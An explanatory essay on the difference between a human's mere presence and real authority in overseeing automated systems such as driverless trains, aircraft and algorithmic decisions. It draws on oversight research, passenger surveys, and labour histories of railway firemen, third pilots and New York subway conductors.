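# Human presence and real oversight of automated systems: elevators, trains and AI rules

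## What it means for a person to oversee an automated system

Human oversight means that a person supervises an automated system and is responsible for stepping in when it goes wrong. Computers now drive metro trains, score loan applications, mark suspicious spots on medical scans and select air passengers for searches. The company or public body that uses such a system often assigns an employee to it, sometimes because the law or customers demand it. Before computers, building owners kept operators in elevators that passengers could have run themselves.

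Engineers, lawyers and journalists call a person who oversees an automated system a "human in the loop". The phrase covers anyone who stands between a machine's output and its effect, or who can interrupt the machine. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that it combines two meanings of "loop". Someone whose colleagues keep her in the loop receives information, but nobody normally expects her to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, so a person in that loop changes what the machine does. A seller who advertises a human in the loop can let buyers assume that the person controls the machine when she only watches it. Wilson and colleagues call such claims humanwashing, after greenwashing.

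When people insist that a human oversee an automated system, that person may have power over the outcome, or their presence may only make the system easier to accept.

### Three attendants

On a hypothetical metro line, a computer drives the trains, and every train also carries an attendant. Here, "attendant" means a staff member in or beside a machine that can run without one.

Ada walks through the train cars and answers questions, but she has no controls. Ben has an emergency stop. Cora has an emergency stop too, and she can refuse to start the train because it stays in the station until she presses a departure button. She also has a driving desk and the training to drive the train onward by hand.

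A passenger sees the same uniform in each case. All three attendants are present, but only Ben and Cora have formal power, meaning that the rules and the equipment let them change what the train does.

Their powers differ in kind. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch. Nothing gets through a gate until a person opens it, which describes Cora's departure button. With a switch, the system runs by default and a person can redirect it, which describes the emergency stop. (Baum and Laux would say that Ben is "on" the loop, and would keep "in" for Cora at her button. Most people use one phrase for both.)

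On paper, Cora is the stronger safeguard, but requiring a button press only guarantees that someone presses the button. If she does so several hundred times a shift without looking at the doors, she is carrying out a step in the departure procedure rather than overseeing it. Baum and Laux make the same point about people who must click "approve" on every case and do so without thinking. They suggest that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better.

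Economists had a name for this gap long before the current arguments about AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a boss has the right to choose among several projects and a subordinate recommends one. The boss studies the projects, at some cost to herself, and with probability E she finds out what each is worth. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because a blind pick could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

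EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of her studying. Her right to decide does its work only in the term EB. In the middle term she signs and the subordinate decides.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about organizations run by people, but the train's computer fits the role of subordinate quite well. Leaving aside the effort involved, extra study is worth B(1 − eα) to the boss per unit of E. That value falls as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher e) and closer to the boss's own wishes (higher α). So the more reliable the computer is, the less Ben or Cora gains by checking it, and the more sensible it becomes to approve what it does without checking. Overload and urgency add to this effect, which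 doesn't require anyone to be lazy.

Real authority over a machine is the power to change or stop the outcome, together with the information, time, skill and protection a person needs to use that power. Protection matters because an attendant who expects a reprimand for every needless stop will probably stop the train less often than she should.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed account of what such a person needs. They assume that the main point of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that a person can reliably do that if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

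Causal power is the ability to affect what matters, in this case the risk. Watching doesn't count, and neither do what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where nobody takes notice of what the person does. Ada can see a coat caught in a door but can't hold the train. A radio would give her some causal power if the control room staff stopped the train when she called, but it would be a pseudo-option if they logged the call and carried on. Ben can deal with the coat, but he has less power over the risk from smoke in a tunnel, where stopping may be wrong and only Cora can bring the train to a platform.

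Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Ada may have the best access, since she is among the passengers all day. If Ben stands at the back with no display and no view of the platform, he has a stop button but little idea when to press it. Cora needs to know more than either of them, because driving by hand takes more knowledge than pressing a button.

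Cora also needs enough time to act. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites research in which people in self-driving cars typically took about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. If Cora takes as long as those drivers, she can't respond from her desk to a hazard that gives her five seconds. Wagner concludes that the drivers are there to reassure the public and to give it someone to hold liable.

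Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that a person can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can tedium. They count oversight as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Ben's job makes it hard to stay attentive, because he has one button that he might press twice a year. Cora has something to do at every station, though repetition has its own dangers. Ada may have plenty of self-control but nothing to use it on. Ben and Cora are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

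Fitting intentions mean wanting to reduce risk while giving other interests due weight. A saboteur lacks them, and a decent employee with a conflict of interest may too. A bonus for punctuality, for example, gives Cora a financial reason to press the button. Sterz and colleagues also note that holding people to account can backfire, because someone who has to file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone if she doubts that she could explain herself. Fitting intentions are also not enough on their own, since Ada's wish for safe trains does not operate the brakes.

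Better job design can ease some of these problems. For example, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links overseers' self-control to stimulating work and some autonomy, and their epistemic access to the chance to master the task.

The scheme is deliberately vague. "Sufficient" and "fitting" set no threshold, and effectiveness comes in degrees, so two inspectors could agree on every fact about Ben and still disagree about whether he is effective enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. On a line that has one serious accident in ten years, it would take a long time to find out. They also stress that an organization can spread oversight across several people. Ada with her radio and a controller with a remote brake may together provide effective oversight, though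 Ada alone would not.

On a common philosophical account, causal power, knowledge and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for something. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that blaming Ada for a crash is a mistake, whatever her job title. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" in this situation, where an organization makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

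Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how people experience overseeing an automated system. They had 274 people watch over a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency came with six possible responses, but a computer left only six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out any others. In the last round, every response led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and reported less knowledge and a smaller part in causing what happened. The researchers found no significant difference between having two, four and six options. Participants could also reject all the options, but that saved nothing, and they did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

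The single-option group also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, because the one option the computer left them was the right one. This is a problem for anyone who wants both safety and responsibility. The participants were mostly inexperienced people in a simulation, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, they seem to have recognized when they had no real choice.

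### What else a person may be there to do

So far the attendant's only purpose has been to reduce risk, but people want a human around for other reasons too. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles for that human. The right-hand column shows how each role applies to the metro line.

| Role | What the person is there for | On the train |
|---|---|---|
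| Corrective | Fixing errors, allowing for unusual cases, countering bias | Cora, and Ben so far as stopping helps |
| Resilience | Taking over or shutting down when the system fails | Ben can shut down, Cora can also drive on |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision | Anyone who knows why the train stopped |
| Dignitary | Treating the people affected as persons | Any of them |
| Accountability | Answering for what happens | Cora and in part Ben; unfair to Ada |
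| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the machine | Any of them |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | Cora at her departure button |
| Warm body | Keeping a job | Any of them |
| Interface | Helping people to use the system | Ada above all |

One person often fills several of these roles, and what she needs depends on which ones. Crootof and colleagues say that a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a person who is there to give reasons needs insight into the decision but no power over it. Someone who is there to absorb liability may only need to be present, though they don't recommend this arrangement. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, as the front of a car takes the force of a collision.

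A person's power to correct an automated system can matter a great deal. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer accuse people of fraud with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the accusations a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 percent is still dreadful, but reviewers could not have reduced the errors without the power to correct them.

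Ada can't correct anything, but passengers may still be glad she is there. She can explain a delay, help someone with a wheelchair or sit with a frightened child. In *Strange Loops*, their paper on the gap between seeming to have a human in charge and having one, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) give the example of grave medical news. Many people want to hear it from a person, even if they don't object to a machine making the prediction.

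Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who tells a driver that an insurance card has to be on paper. Because a person is saying it, the driver wrongly supposes that a good enough argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to bend the rule. They call this skeuomorphic humanity, after design features like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. They argue that it harms both the driver, who loses any real chance to contest the decision, and the public, which can't properly debate whether to automate a task when it doesn't realize the task is already automated.

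A figurehead role is a post that its creators present as oversight but whose holder cannot in practice change the outcome. Ada is not a figurehead when she wears a jacket marked "Passenger Help", because her job isn't presented as oversight. She would become one, with the same duties and pay, if the company seated her at the front behind a console that doesn't work, or announced that a safety officer supervises every journey. Ben would become one if his button stopped working and the company kept advertising it.

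A comforting figurehead can do harm even while the trains are safe. Passengers who believe that somebody is watching have less reason to press for better door sensors, and Ada is the nearest person to blame when a sensor fails. Crootof and colleagues make a related complaint that people who want to protect a job often defend it by arguing that it catches errors. A regulator worried about errors might do better to demand a better machine, and the public should be able to argue about jobs directly when those are the concern.

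### Presence requirements and authority requirements

Rules can be divided the same way. A company meets a presence requirement by having a person there or getting a person's signature. It meets an authority requirement only if the person can change the outcome and has what she needs to do so. "Every train shall carry a member of staff" is a presence requirement, so the company can meet it with either Ada or Cora.

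The rule "Every train shall carry a member of staff with an emergency stop" is harder to classify. It looks like an authority requirement because it rules out Ada, but the company can meet it by putting Ben at the back of the train, where he cannot see the doors, under a manager who docks his pay for delays. The rule guarantees only his formal power to stop the train. An authority requirement for this line would also have to cover what Ben can see, how long he works, what training he gets and what happens to him after he stops a train in good faith.

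Rules that require effective oversight are harder to enforce than rules that require only a person's presence. An inspector can count attendants from the platform and test a button in a minute, but finding out whether an attendant would notice a trapped coat at the end of a long shift takes something closer to an experiment. That may be one reason lawmakers settle for presence, though Baum and Laux read European law as containing both kinds of rule.

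Requiring a person to be present is enough if lawmakers want to save Ada's job or make sure that passengers have someone to talk to at midnight. Giving Ada a brake handle would then only add cost and one more thing that could go wrong. But if lawmakers want somebody to be able to stop the train, a presence requirement falls short.

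## What people want when they ask for a human

Passengers often say they want staff on automated vehicles. Dong, DiScenna and Guerra (2019), in *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses*, surveyed 891 members of a transit pass programme at the University of Pennsylvania. Two-thirds were willing to ride a driverless bus with a transit employee on board to monitor the bus and serve customers, but only 13% were willing to ride without an employee.

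It isn't clear from this result what the passengers wanted the employee to do. Someone who monitors a bus may not be able to stop it, so one passenger could have pictured Ben with his emergency stop, while another pictured Ada answering questions. People can want several things when they ask for a human, and some of them have nothing to do with controlling the machine.

### The wishes inside the request

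In May 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,112 adult US citizens to choose any number of items from a list of "disadvantages of riding in a driverless taxi" compared with one that has a human driver. The most common choices were technical malfunctions and job losses for drivers, at 59% each, followed by difficulty with unexpected situations (53%), a lack of human assistance (49%) and confusion about liability after accidents (40%) (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2026). Because YouGov supplied the list, these may not be the worries people would have raised themselves.

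Someone who is there to handle malfunctions and surprises must be able to control the vehicle; a kind manner is not enough. For *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, Stewart and Harris (2019) ran four focus groups with 18 people in Britain. Participants wanted a second pilot in case the first had a heart attack or made a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. Every group also brought up the Germanwings pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015.

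Some people would rather have control themselves. In a survey by AAA, the American motoring organization, 72% of US adults said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong (METRO Magazine, *Only 12% of drivers would feel safe in driverless car, report says*, 2020).

People may also want a human on board to protect them from other passengers. Bellone, Ismailogullari and colleagues (2021), in *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport*, describe a Finnish study by Salonen in which people who had just ridden a driverless shuttle bus felt safer in traffic than on an ordinary bus, but less secure on board. An attendant who is there to protect passengers needs authority over people, and perhaps a radio, but rarely needs to control the vehicle. Riders in Washington Heights, New York, also raised personal safety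 when they protested to keep the attendants in their subway elevators. But staff can also be a threat. In the YouGov poll, 29% counted a lower risk of harm from a human driver as an advantage of driverless taxis.

Helping with a wheelchair or a missed stop requires no control, so Ada is enough for that. But not everyone wants her company. In a YouGov survey, 34% of respondents listed the lack of social interaction as an advantage of driverless taxis, while 27% listed it as a disadvantage.

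People who want someone to appeal to need a person who can change the decision, though that person doesn't have to be present when the machine makes it. The motor vehicle clerk who can't bend the rule about paper insurance cards can't help them, even if she listens. In a British experiment on visas and parking permits, Horvath, James and colleagues found that the chance to appeal made AI systems seem fairer and more acceptable (*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023).

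People who want someone to blame may not need a human present either. A law that makes the taxi company pay for every accident would clear up much of the confusion about liability. But blaming an individual is fair only if she had control.

Some people want a human kept on to protect jobs, which only requires that someone be paid. In YouGov's survey, 59% of respondents worried about taxi drivers, and 43% expected driverless cars to be bad for the job market. Bellone and colleagues also mention a study of driverless buses in Trikala, Greece, which some residents opposed for political or ideological reasons tied to a fear of job losses. But when 50 students and professors at a European rail summer school filled in a questionnaire about driverless trains in 2014, 62% were unconcerned about drivers' jobs because they thought the drivers could retrain.

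Someone thinking of breakdowns and someone thinking of jobs can give the same answer when a poll asks whether they want a human. A poll in which most people say yes therefore leaves open how much power that human should have.

### Is it the presence or the power that reassures?

If people who ask for a human want real oversight, an attendant with more power should reassure them more. Research on flying partly tests this, because a pilot can control an aircraft without being in it.

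For *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions about Autonomous Auto-Pilots* (2014), Rice, Kraemer and colleagues recruited 104 Americans and 97 Indians online. Each participant imagined flights with a human pilot in the cockpit, a fully autonomous autopilot, or a human pilot flying the plane by remote control from the ground, and rated their comfort, trust and willingness from −3 to +3. Both nationalities gave the pilot in the cockpit a clearly positive score and the other two a negative one. The remote pilot and the autopilot scored almost the same, even though only the remote pilot is human.

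Passengers may have doubted that the remote pilot really had the power to control the plane, so we can't conclude that they care about presence but not power. A radio link can fail or come under attack. One member of Stewart and Harris's focus groups said that "Wi-Fi fails all the time", and others worried about hackers. A pilot on the plane also has a strong reason to be careful, because her own life is at risk. Some focus group members did say they would feel better if somebody on the ground could take over, but they meant as a backup for a pilot who was still on board.

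Winter, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Indian and American Consumer Perceptions of Cockpit Configuration Policy*, compared flights with two pilots aboard, one aboard and one on the ground, or both on the ground. Participants strongly opposed having both pilots on the ground, but most accepted it for cargo flights. Fear for their own lives seems to explain this better than a general objection to remote control.

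Other results suggest that operators' appearance matters even when their control over the system is the same. In *Perceptions of cockpit configurations*, 433 Indian and American participants were all more willing to fly with any pair of human pilots than with an autonomous cockpit. But Indian men were less willing to fly with two women than with the other pairs, even though two women have the same controls as two men.

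Johnson (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing User Trust in Urban Air Mobility Autonomous Passenger Systems*, went further by testing a pilot who had no power. Forty people each took two simulated trips in a pilotless air taxi over Chicago. The first trip had no cabin display. On the second, each group of ten had one of four displays: flight information, a remote pilot's voice, or one of two videos of the pilot. "Captain Wright" told passengers that he was monitoring their aircraft from the ground, but he was actually a hired freelancer whom Johnson had filmed reading a script. In one video he wore a pilot's uniform and seemed to be sitting in a control tower, and in the other he said the same words wearing a polo shirt in an office.

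Passengers who saw the uniform trusted the aircraft significantly more than the other groups did, after allowing for their trust on the first trip. The evidence is weak because each group had only ten people, many of them students. The backdrop also changed along with the clothes, and eight of the ten people who saw the polo shirt were women, compared with four in each of the other groups. Still, the uniform seems to have increased trust even though the captain couldn't have done anything for the passengers.

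Most of the respondents at the rail summer school said that driverless trains did not worry them, yet 72% of the men and 93% of the women thought that such a train should have a driver's room, even though nobody would drive from it. The sample had only 14 women and everyone had an interest in railways, so the percentages mean little for passengers in general. But if people who study trains want an empty cab, a person in that cab with no control over the train would probably reassure many others.

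None of these studies compares equally visible attendants with different powers. Rice and colleagues moved the pilot out of sight but kept a human at the controls, while Johnson changed the pilot's appearance and gave him no controls in either version. An experiment could put Ada, Ben and Cora on otherwise identical trains, tell one group of passengers exactly what each can do, and show a second group only the uniforms. Both groups would rate how safe they feel. If the first group preferred Cora and the second couldn't tell the three apart, people would care about power but be unable to see who has it.

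### When the human reviews a decision

Research on official decisions gets closer to this, because participants usually read a description of what the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people to judge procedures for directing police patrols, admitting pupils to schools and matching refugees with towns. Each participant read about one of four procedures, without learning how any case turned out:

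| Procedure | Who analyses the case | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | An official | The official |
| High involvement | A computer and, every time, an official | The official |
| Low involvement | A computer and, only sometimes, an official | The official |
| Machine only | A computer | The computer, and nobody can override it |

The high-involvement procedure received the best fairness scores and the machine alone the worst. The official has the same formal authority in both mixed procedures, but in one she usually relies on the computer's analysis alone. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when she examined every case, which is the best evidence here that people want a human to consider their case as well as sign the decision.

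The experiment doesn't show that people want as much human power as possible, because the official working alone wasn't the procedure they favored most. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people hardly distinguish between a human who does everything and a machine that does most of the work. Beliefs about accuracy explain part of the differences, so participants may have thought that two analyses are better than one. The experiment also had no procedure in which an official studies every file but can't change the result, so it can't separate the effect of her attention from the effect of her power.

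Horvath and colleagues found a case where people wanted less human input. In their conjoint experiment, participants chose between invented systems that all combined officials with AI but differed in several features at once, such as accuracy, cost and the share of work that humans do. People preferred more human involvement for visas, and for parking permits when officials had little discretion. When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people preferred to limit the officials' input, perhaps because they feared favouritism or inconsistency. Human involvement also did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy or high cost.

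Some experiments only compare human oversight with none. Martin and Waldman, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that a human in the loop makes algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. *Legit or Not* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis with 164 participants, found the same for local government in the Netherlands. A 2021 review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, includes an experiment in which oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but purely human decisions still ranked higher. That conflicts with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's ranking. The review's other results also vary, and some studies found no difference between human and algorithmic decisions.

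People sometimes prefer the machine, because adding a human reassures them only if they expect that human to treat them well. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students considered an admissions algorithm fairer and less biased than a human committee. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers.

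Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told their participants how often the official looks at the evidence, but in practice a train passenger sees only a uniform, and a loan applicant may see only a line in a letter saying that a member of staff reviewed the decision. Even if people do care about real authority, an organization can often satisfy them with the appearance of it, because they cannot check whether it is real.

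### Does the reluctance fade?

People who object to an unstaffed machine in a survey may stop objecting once they have used it, as passengers eventually did with automatic elevators. If so, their survey answers are a poor basis for a permanent staffing rule. Dong and colleagues treat the employee partly as a way to get passengers onto the first driverless buses, and warn that switching abruptly to unstaffed ones would put many riders off.

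Bellone and colleagues surveyed 837 passengers on small automated buses in Gdansk, Helsinki, Kongsberg and Tallinn. Every bus carried a safety operator who could take over the driving. In all four cities, most respondents said they would use the service without an operator in future. Compared with the 13% in Philadelphia, that looks like a large change in attitude.

But these were different people answering a different question. The European passengers had chosen to try a free robot bus, and most of the roughly 15,000 riders didn't answer the survey. People who were frightened of the buses presumably stayed off them. The buses averaged 7 to 8 kilometres per hour, about the pace of a slow jog, and the passengers had only ridden them with an operator aboard. In Gdansk, where people were most willing to do without the operator, the operator was also there to help with the paper form. Above all,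 nobody asked the passengers what they thought before they got on, so the survey can't show that the ride changed their minds.

Comparisons of opinion polls over time have a similar weakness. Stewart and Harris cite a 2003 survey in which 10.5% of respondents said they would fly on an airliner without a pilot, and a 2015 survey in which 34.8% said they probably would. The questions differed, and no airline offered such flights between the surveys, so habit can't explain the rise.

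Three polls asked Americans how enthusiastic they were about the development of driverless cars. The share who were very or somewhat enthusiastic was 26% in March 2025 (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2025), 25% in September 2025 (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, September edition, 2025) and 32% in May 2026. The rise is slightly more than sampling error would easily explain. Only 4% of people in the 2026 poll said they had ridden in a driverless car, so most of the new enthusiasm must have come from something other than riding in one. In the same poll, 55% said they probably or definitely would not want to ride in one.

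Researchers would get better evidence by asking the same passengers before their first ride and again after several months without staff. They would also need to ask about each wish separately, because some may fade while others remain. A few hundred uneventful trips could end someone's fear of a malfunction, but a wheelchair user would still need help crossing a gap. Salonen's Finnish passengers had already ridden the driverless bus when they said they felt safer in traffic but less secure with the other people on board.

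## How the demand for a human is turned into a job

When passengers tell pollsters that they want staff on trains, their wish becomes a job only if someone gets it into a text that binds an employer, such as a law, a union contract or a condition on an operating licence. The employer then writes a job description, and supervisors decide what the employee does each day. The final text may require only one employee per train, even if passengers wanted someone who could hold the train when a coat catches in the door.

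The person's authority can be lost at any of these steps, mostly for mundane reasons. Negotiators need terms that both sides can accept, and a head count suits them because it is much easier to check than authority. Authority also costs the employer more, because the person needs controls and training, and the service slows down whenever she uses the controls. Passengers seldom take part in the negotiations, which are usually between unions, companies and officials, any of whom may claim to speak for the public.

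### Three theories of the empty post

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that politics often gives a large, unorganized public something reassuring, such as a law with a noble purpose, while small organized groups get the money, jobs or permits. On this theory, people stop watching once they are reassured, so their worry should fade when the law passes or a uniformed worker appears, regardless of what that worker can do.

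In a 1977 paper on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations set up departments and job titles because outsiders expect them, but keep the daily work separate from that official structure. Managers avoid looking too closely at whether the structure achieves anything, since the answer might embarrass them. This theory predicts that an employer will keep a post after its duties have gone and be content not to check whether it still serves a purpose.

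Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organizations, studied American anti-discrimination law, which banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to treat these as evidence that the employer had complied. Her theory predicts that if a law vaguely requires human oversight, companies will design a convenient version of the job and officials will later accept it as the standard.

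A plainer explanation competes with all three: the post may last exactly as long as a union can stop the trains.

### Firemen without a fire

A fireman on a steam locomotive stoked the furnace. He also watched the track from the left side of the cab while the engineer watched from the right, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q.* (1964). Diesels have no furnace, and when they entered service in the early 1930s, an engineer ran them alone.

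In 1935 the firemen's union threatened to strike against one railroad, and by 1937 it had a national agreement. According to Morris Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, the agreement put a fireman on the main passenger trains and on any diesel with more than 90,000 pounds resting on its driving wheels. The union had won the job anew, although Time's 1962 report *Railroads* described diesel firemen as survivors of the steam era. The weight limit was easy to check, but a Canadian royal commission later found no evidence that it had anything to do with safety.

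State "full-crew" laws also relied on things that an inspector could count. An Arkansas act of 1907 required railroads with more than 50 miles of line to staff any freight train of more than 25 cars with an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Because the act listed job titles, it still required a fireman after locomotives no longer had fires to tend.

Railway unions were the main lobbyists for full-crew laws, but in 1958 Arkansas voters also decisively rejected a proposal to repeal their state's. The U.S. Supreme Court noted the vote when it upheld the Arkansas laws ten years later. The vote is the best evidence of public demand in any of these disputes, though presumably few of the voters understood a fireman's job on a diesel freight train.

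An employer can also take away a job's duties without abolishing the job. In 1956 the Canadian Pacific Railway was arguing with the firemen's union over whether freight and yard diesels needed firemen. During the dispute, Horowitz reports, the company sent its crews a bulletin on the fireman's duties. He was to help the engineer follow the operating rules. He did not have to patrol the engine unless the engineer told him to, or make mechanical checks once the shop staff had made theirs. The company also gave engine crews no repair tools.

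So when the union told the royal commission that firemen were useful for mechanical help, the company could point to its own bulletin. The commissioners sided with the company, but they also had evidence from railways that already ran diesels safely without firemen. Lauren Edelman's theory fits this episode quite well, since the employer defined the job and public officials then judged it largely by that definition. The plainer explanation fits the firemen's strike that followed in May 1958. The other rail unions gave them too little support, the trains kept running, and the firemen gave up after three days.

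American railroads began their own campaign in 1959, claiming that "featherbedding", or paying for unneeded workers, cost them $500 million a year. The railroads and the unions jointly requested a presidential commission, as Kennedy (1962) recalled in his *Statement by the President Upon Receiving Report of the Presidential Railroad Commission*. The commission's public members found that firemen spent more than 90% of their time as lookouts, a job that a brakeman in the same freight cab could usually do. They recommended phasing out more than 40,000 firemen.

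The unions refused, a national strike loomed, and Congress ordered compulsory arbitration. In November 1963 the arbitrators ruled that the railroads could eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The panel's two union members dissented, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *The Railroads* (1963).

The arbitrators, however, rejected the charge that firemen did no useful work, and let the union choose which 10% of crews should keep one, on grounds of safety or workload. They also found firemen necessary on yard engines without a working dead-man control, a device that stops the train if the engineer collapses. In the Arkansas case, many railroad employees testified about firemen who had spotted a danger in time to help avert a serious accident. The railroads themselves agreed that passenger trains still needed firemen, because nobody else sat in the cab with the engineer.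 A law that set crews by job title therefore treated firemen whose job was essential the same as those who mostly duplicated someone else's work.

The accident record after the award settled very little. *The Effect of the Removal of the Firemen on Railroad Accidents, 1962-1967* (Fisher and Kraft, 1971) reports that firemen's hours fell by more than half between 1963 and 1967, while railroad accidents rose by 50%. But accidents had been rising before the award too, and the unions themselves argued that trains had become longer and faster. The Supreme Court found the evidence inconclusive and left the question to legislatures.

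In 1970 the union took econometric evidence to another panel, Presidential Emergency Board No. 177. *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970) judged the evidence too weak to justify bringing back the 18,000 jobs that the railroads had cut. The board recommended leaving the remaining jobs unfilled as firemen left, and asked the union to promise not to oppose the repeal of state full-crew laws. Arkansas voters, who had no part in this bargain, had chosen to keep theirs twelve years earlier.

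The outcome fits Murray Edelman's theory. The organized parties traded jobs against savings, which the railroads estimated at over a billion dollars in six years, and the public's law depended on a union's continued willingness to defend it. Meyer and Rowan's theory fits less well, because the railroads ran a publicity campaign against the fireman rather than quietly keeping him in a ceremonial role.

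### The third pilot

After a series of accidents involving four-engine airliners in the 1940s, American aviation regulators considered requiring a flight engineer in addition to the two pilots. Most manufacturers opposed the idea, but Lockheed at first supported it because it had already designed its Constellation around a flight engineer, and a rival airliner with a smaller crew would have been cheaper to run.

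In 1948 regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds, according to the chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped this weight limit in 1965 and began to judge crew size by workload. In 1967 it certified Boeing's 737 as a two-pilot aircraft, but the main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted a crew of three. United Airlines flew the 737 with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

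*Flying the Line*, ALPA's own history, reports that the occupant of the third seat "had nothing to do". After securing the job, the union spent years trying to get managers to give him "meaningful duties". United's pilots had a strong motive to keep the seat because they expected mass layoffs without it.

The job's conditions could also give a third pilot good reason not to point out a captain's mistakes. Wien Air Alaska fired and rehired its third pilots every year, so that they never got past probation.

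Still, ALPA had a serious safety case. A third person could look out for other aircraft, share the work in difficult moments and help if a pilot fell ill. A 1969 study by United and ALPA found that the third crew member spotted significantly more traffic than either of the pilots. Federal arbitrators accepted in 1970 that a third pilot would add to safety while the 737 was new. But pilots disagreed among themselves. After Delta's pilots had flown the two-pilot DC-9 for a year, a union colleague polled 75 of them, and only two wanted a third crew member.

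ALPA threatened a national shutdown in early 1981. It called off the shutdown after reaching an agreement with the Reagan administration, which appointed a task force (The Christian Science Monitor, *For the record (4)*, 1981). The three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general. They concluded that two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as three-person crews, and that adding a third person to the new jets "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

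The public had little visible part in this dispute. The task force held ten days of hearings and took testimony from unions, pilots' associations, airlines, manufacturers and one retired general. The list of witnesses includes no passengers' organization, although some members of the public sent letters.

Even the union's leaders did not all demand a third pilot for safety reasons. An aide to J. J. O'Donnell, ALPA's president, later said that O'Donnell had never really believed the DC-9 needed one. Tom Ashwood, another senior officer, called the task force a set-up whose results "were known beforehand". If Ashwood was right, others had already made the decision, though not necessarily the wrong one, and the hearings let the pilots feel heard, as Murray Edelman thought laws did for the public.

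The third seat on the 737 fits Meyer and Rowan's argument better than the firemen did, because the post existed apart from the work. But passengers couldn't see into the cockpit, and United kept the post because of its union contract rather than for appearances.

Lauren Edelman's theory applies to the FAA's new workload rule. A manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew was large enough, but nobody had a very good way to measure workload. The usual method was to compare the time each task takes with the time available, using earlier aircraft as a guide. ALPA complained that the tests on the latest DC-9 left out mental workload. The McLucas task force nevertheless approved the manufacturer's techniques because they matched the state of the art, so industry practice became the test of compliance. But the task force also analysed the accident data itself and recommended adding working airline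 pilots to the FAA's certification teams.

### The conductor at the doors

New York's subway conductors differ because they control the doors. On most trains, an operator drives from the front while a conductor, usually near the middle, works the doors and watches the platform. If a coat is caught, the conductor can reopen the doors and hold the train. Conductors must also point at a striped board on the platform before opening the doors, to confirm that the train has stopped in the right place. This gives supervisors at least some evidence that conductors are paying attention.

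In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required a conductor on every subway train more than two cars long. Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill* (2025), a statement from five organizations, describes this as a rule about "the presence of a conductor". If so, the bill would have protected conductors' jobs without guaranteeing them any control over the train. The transit authority already runs some lines with one person, who drives and works the doors. It could have had drivers work the doors on the other lines too, and met the requirement by keeping conductors aboard.

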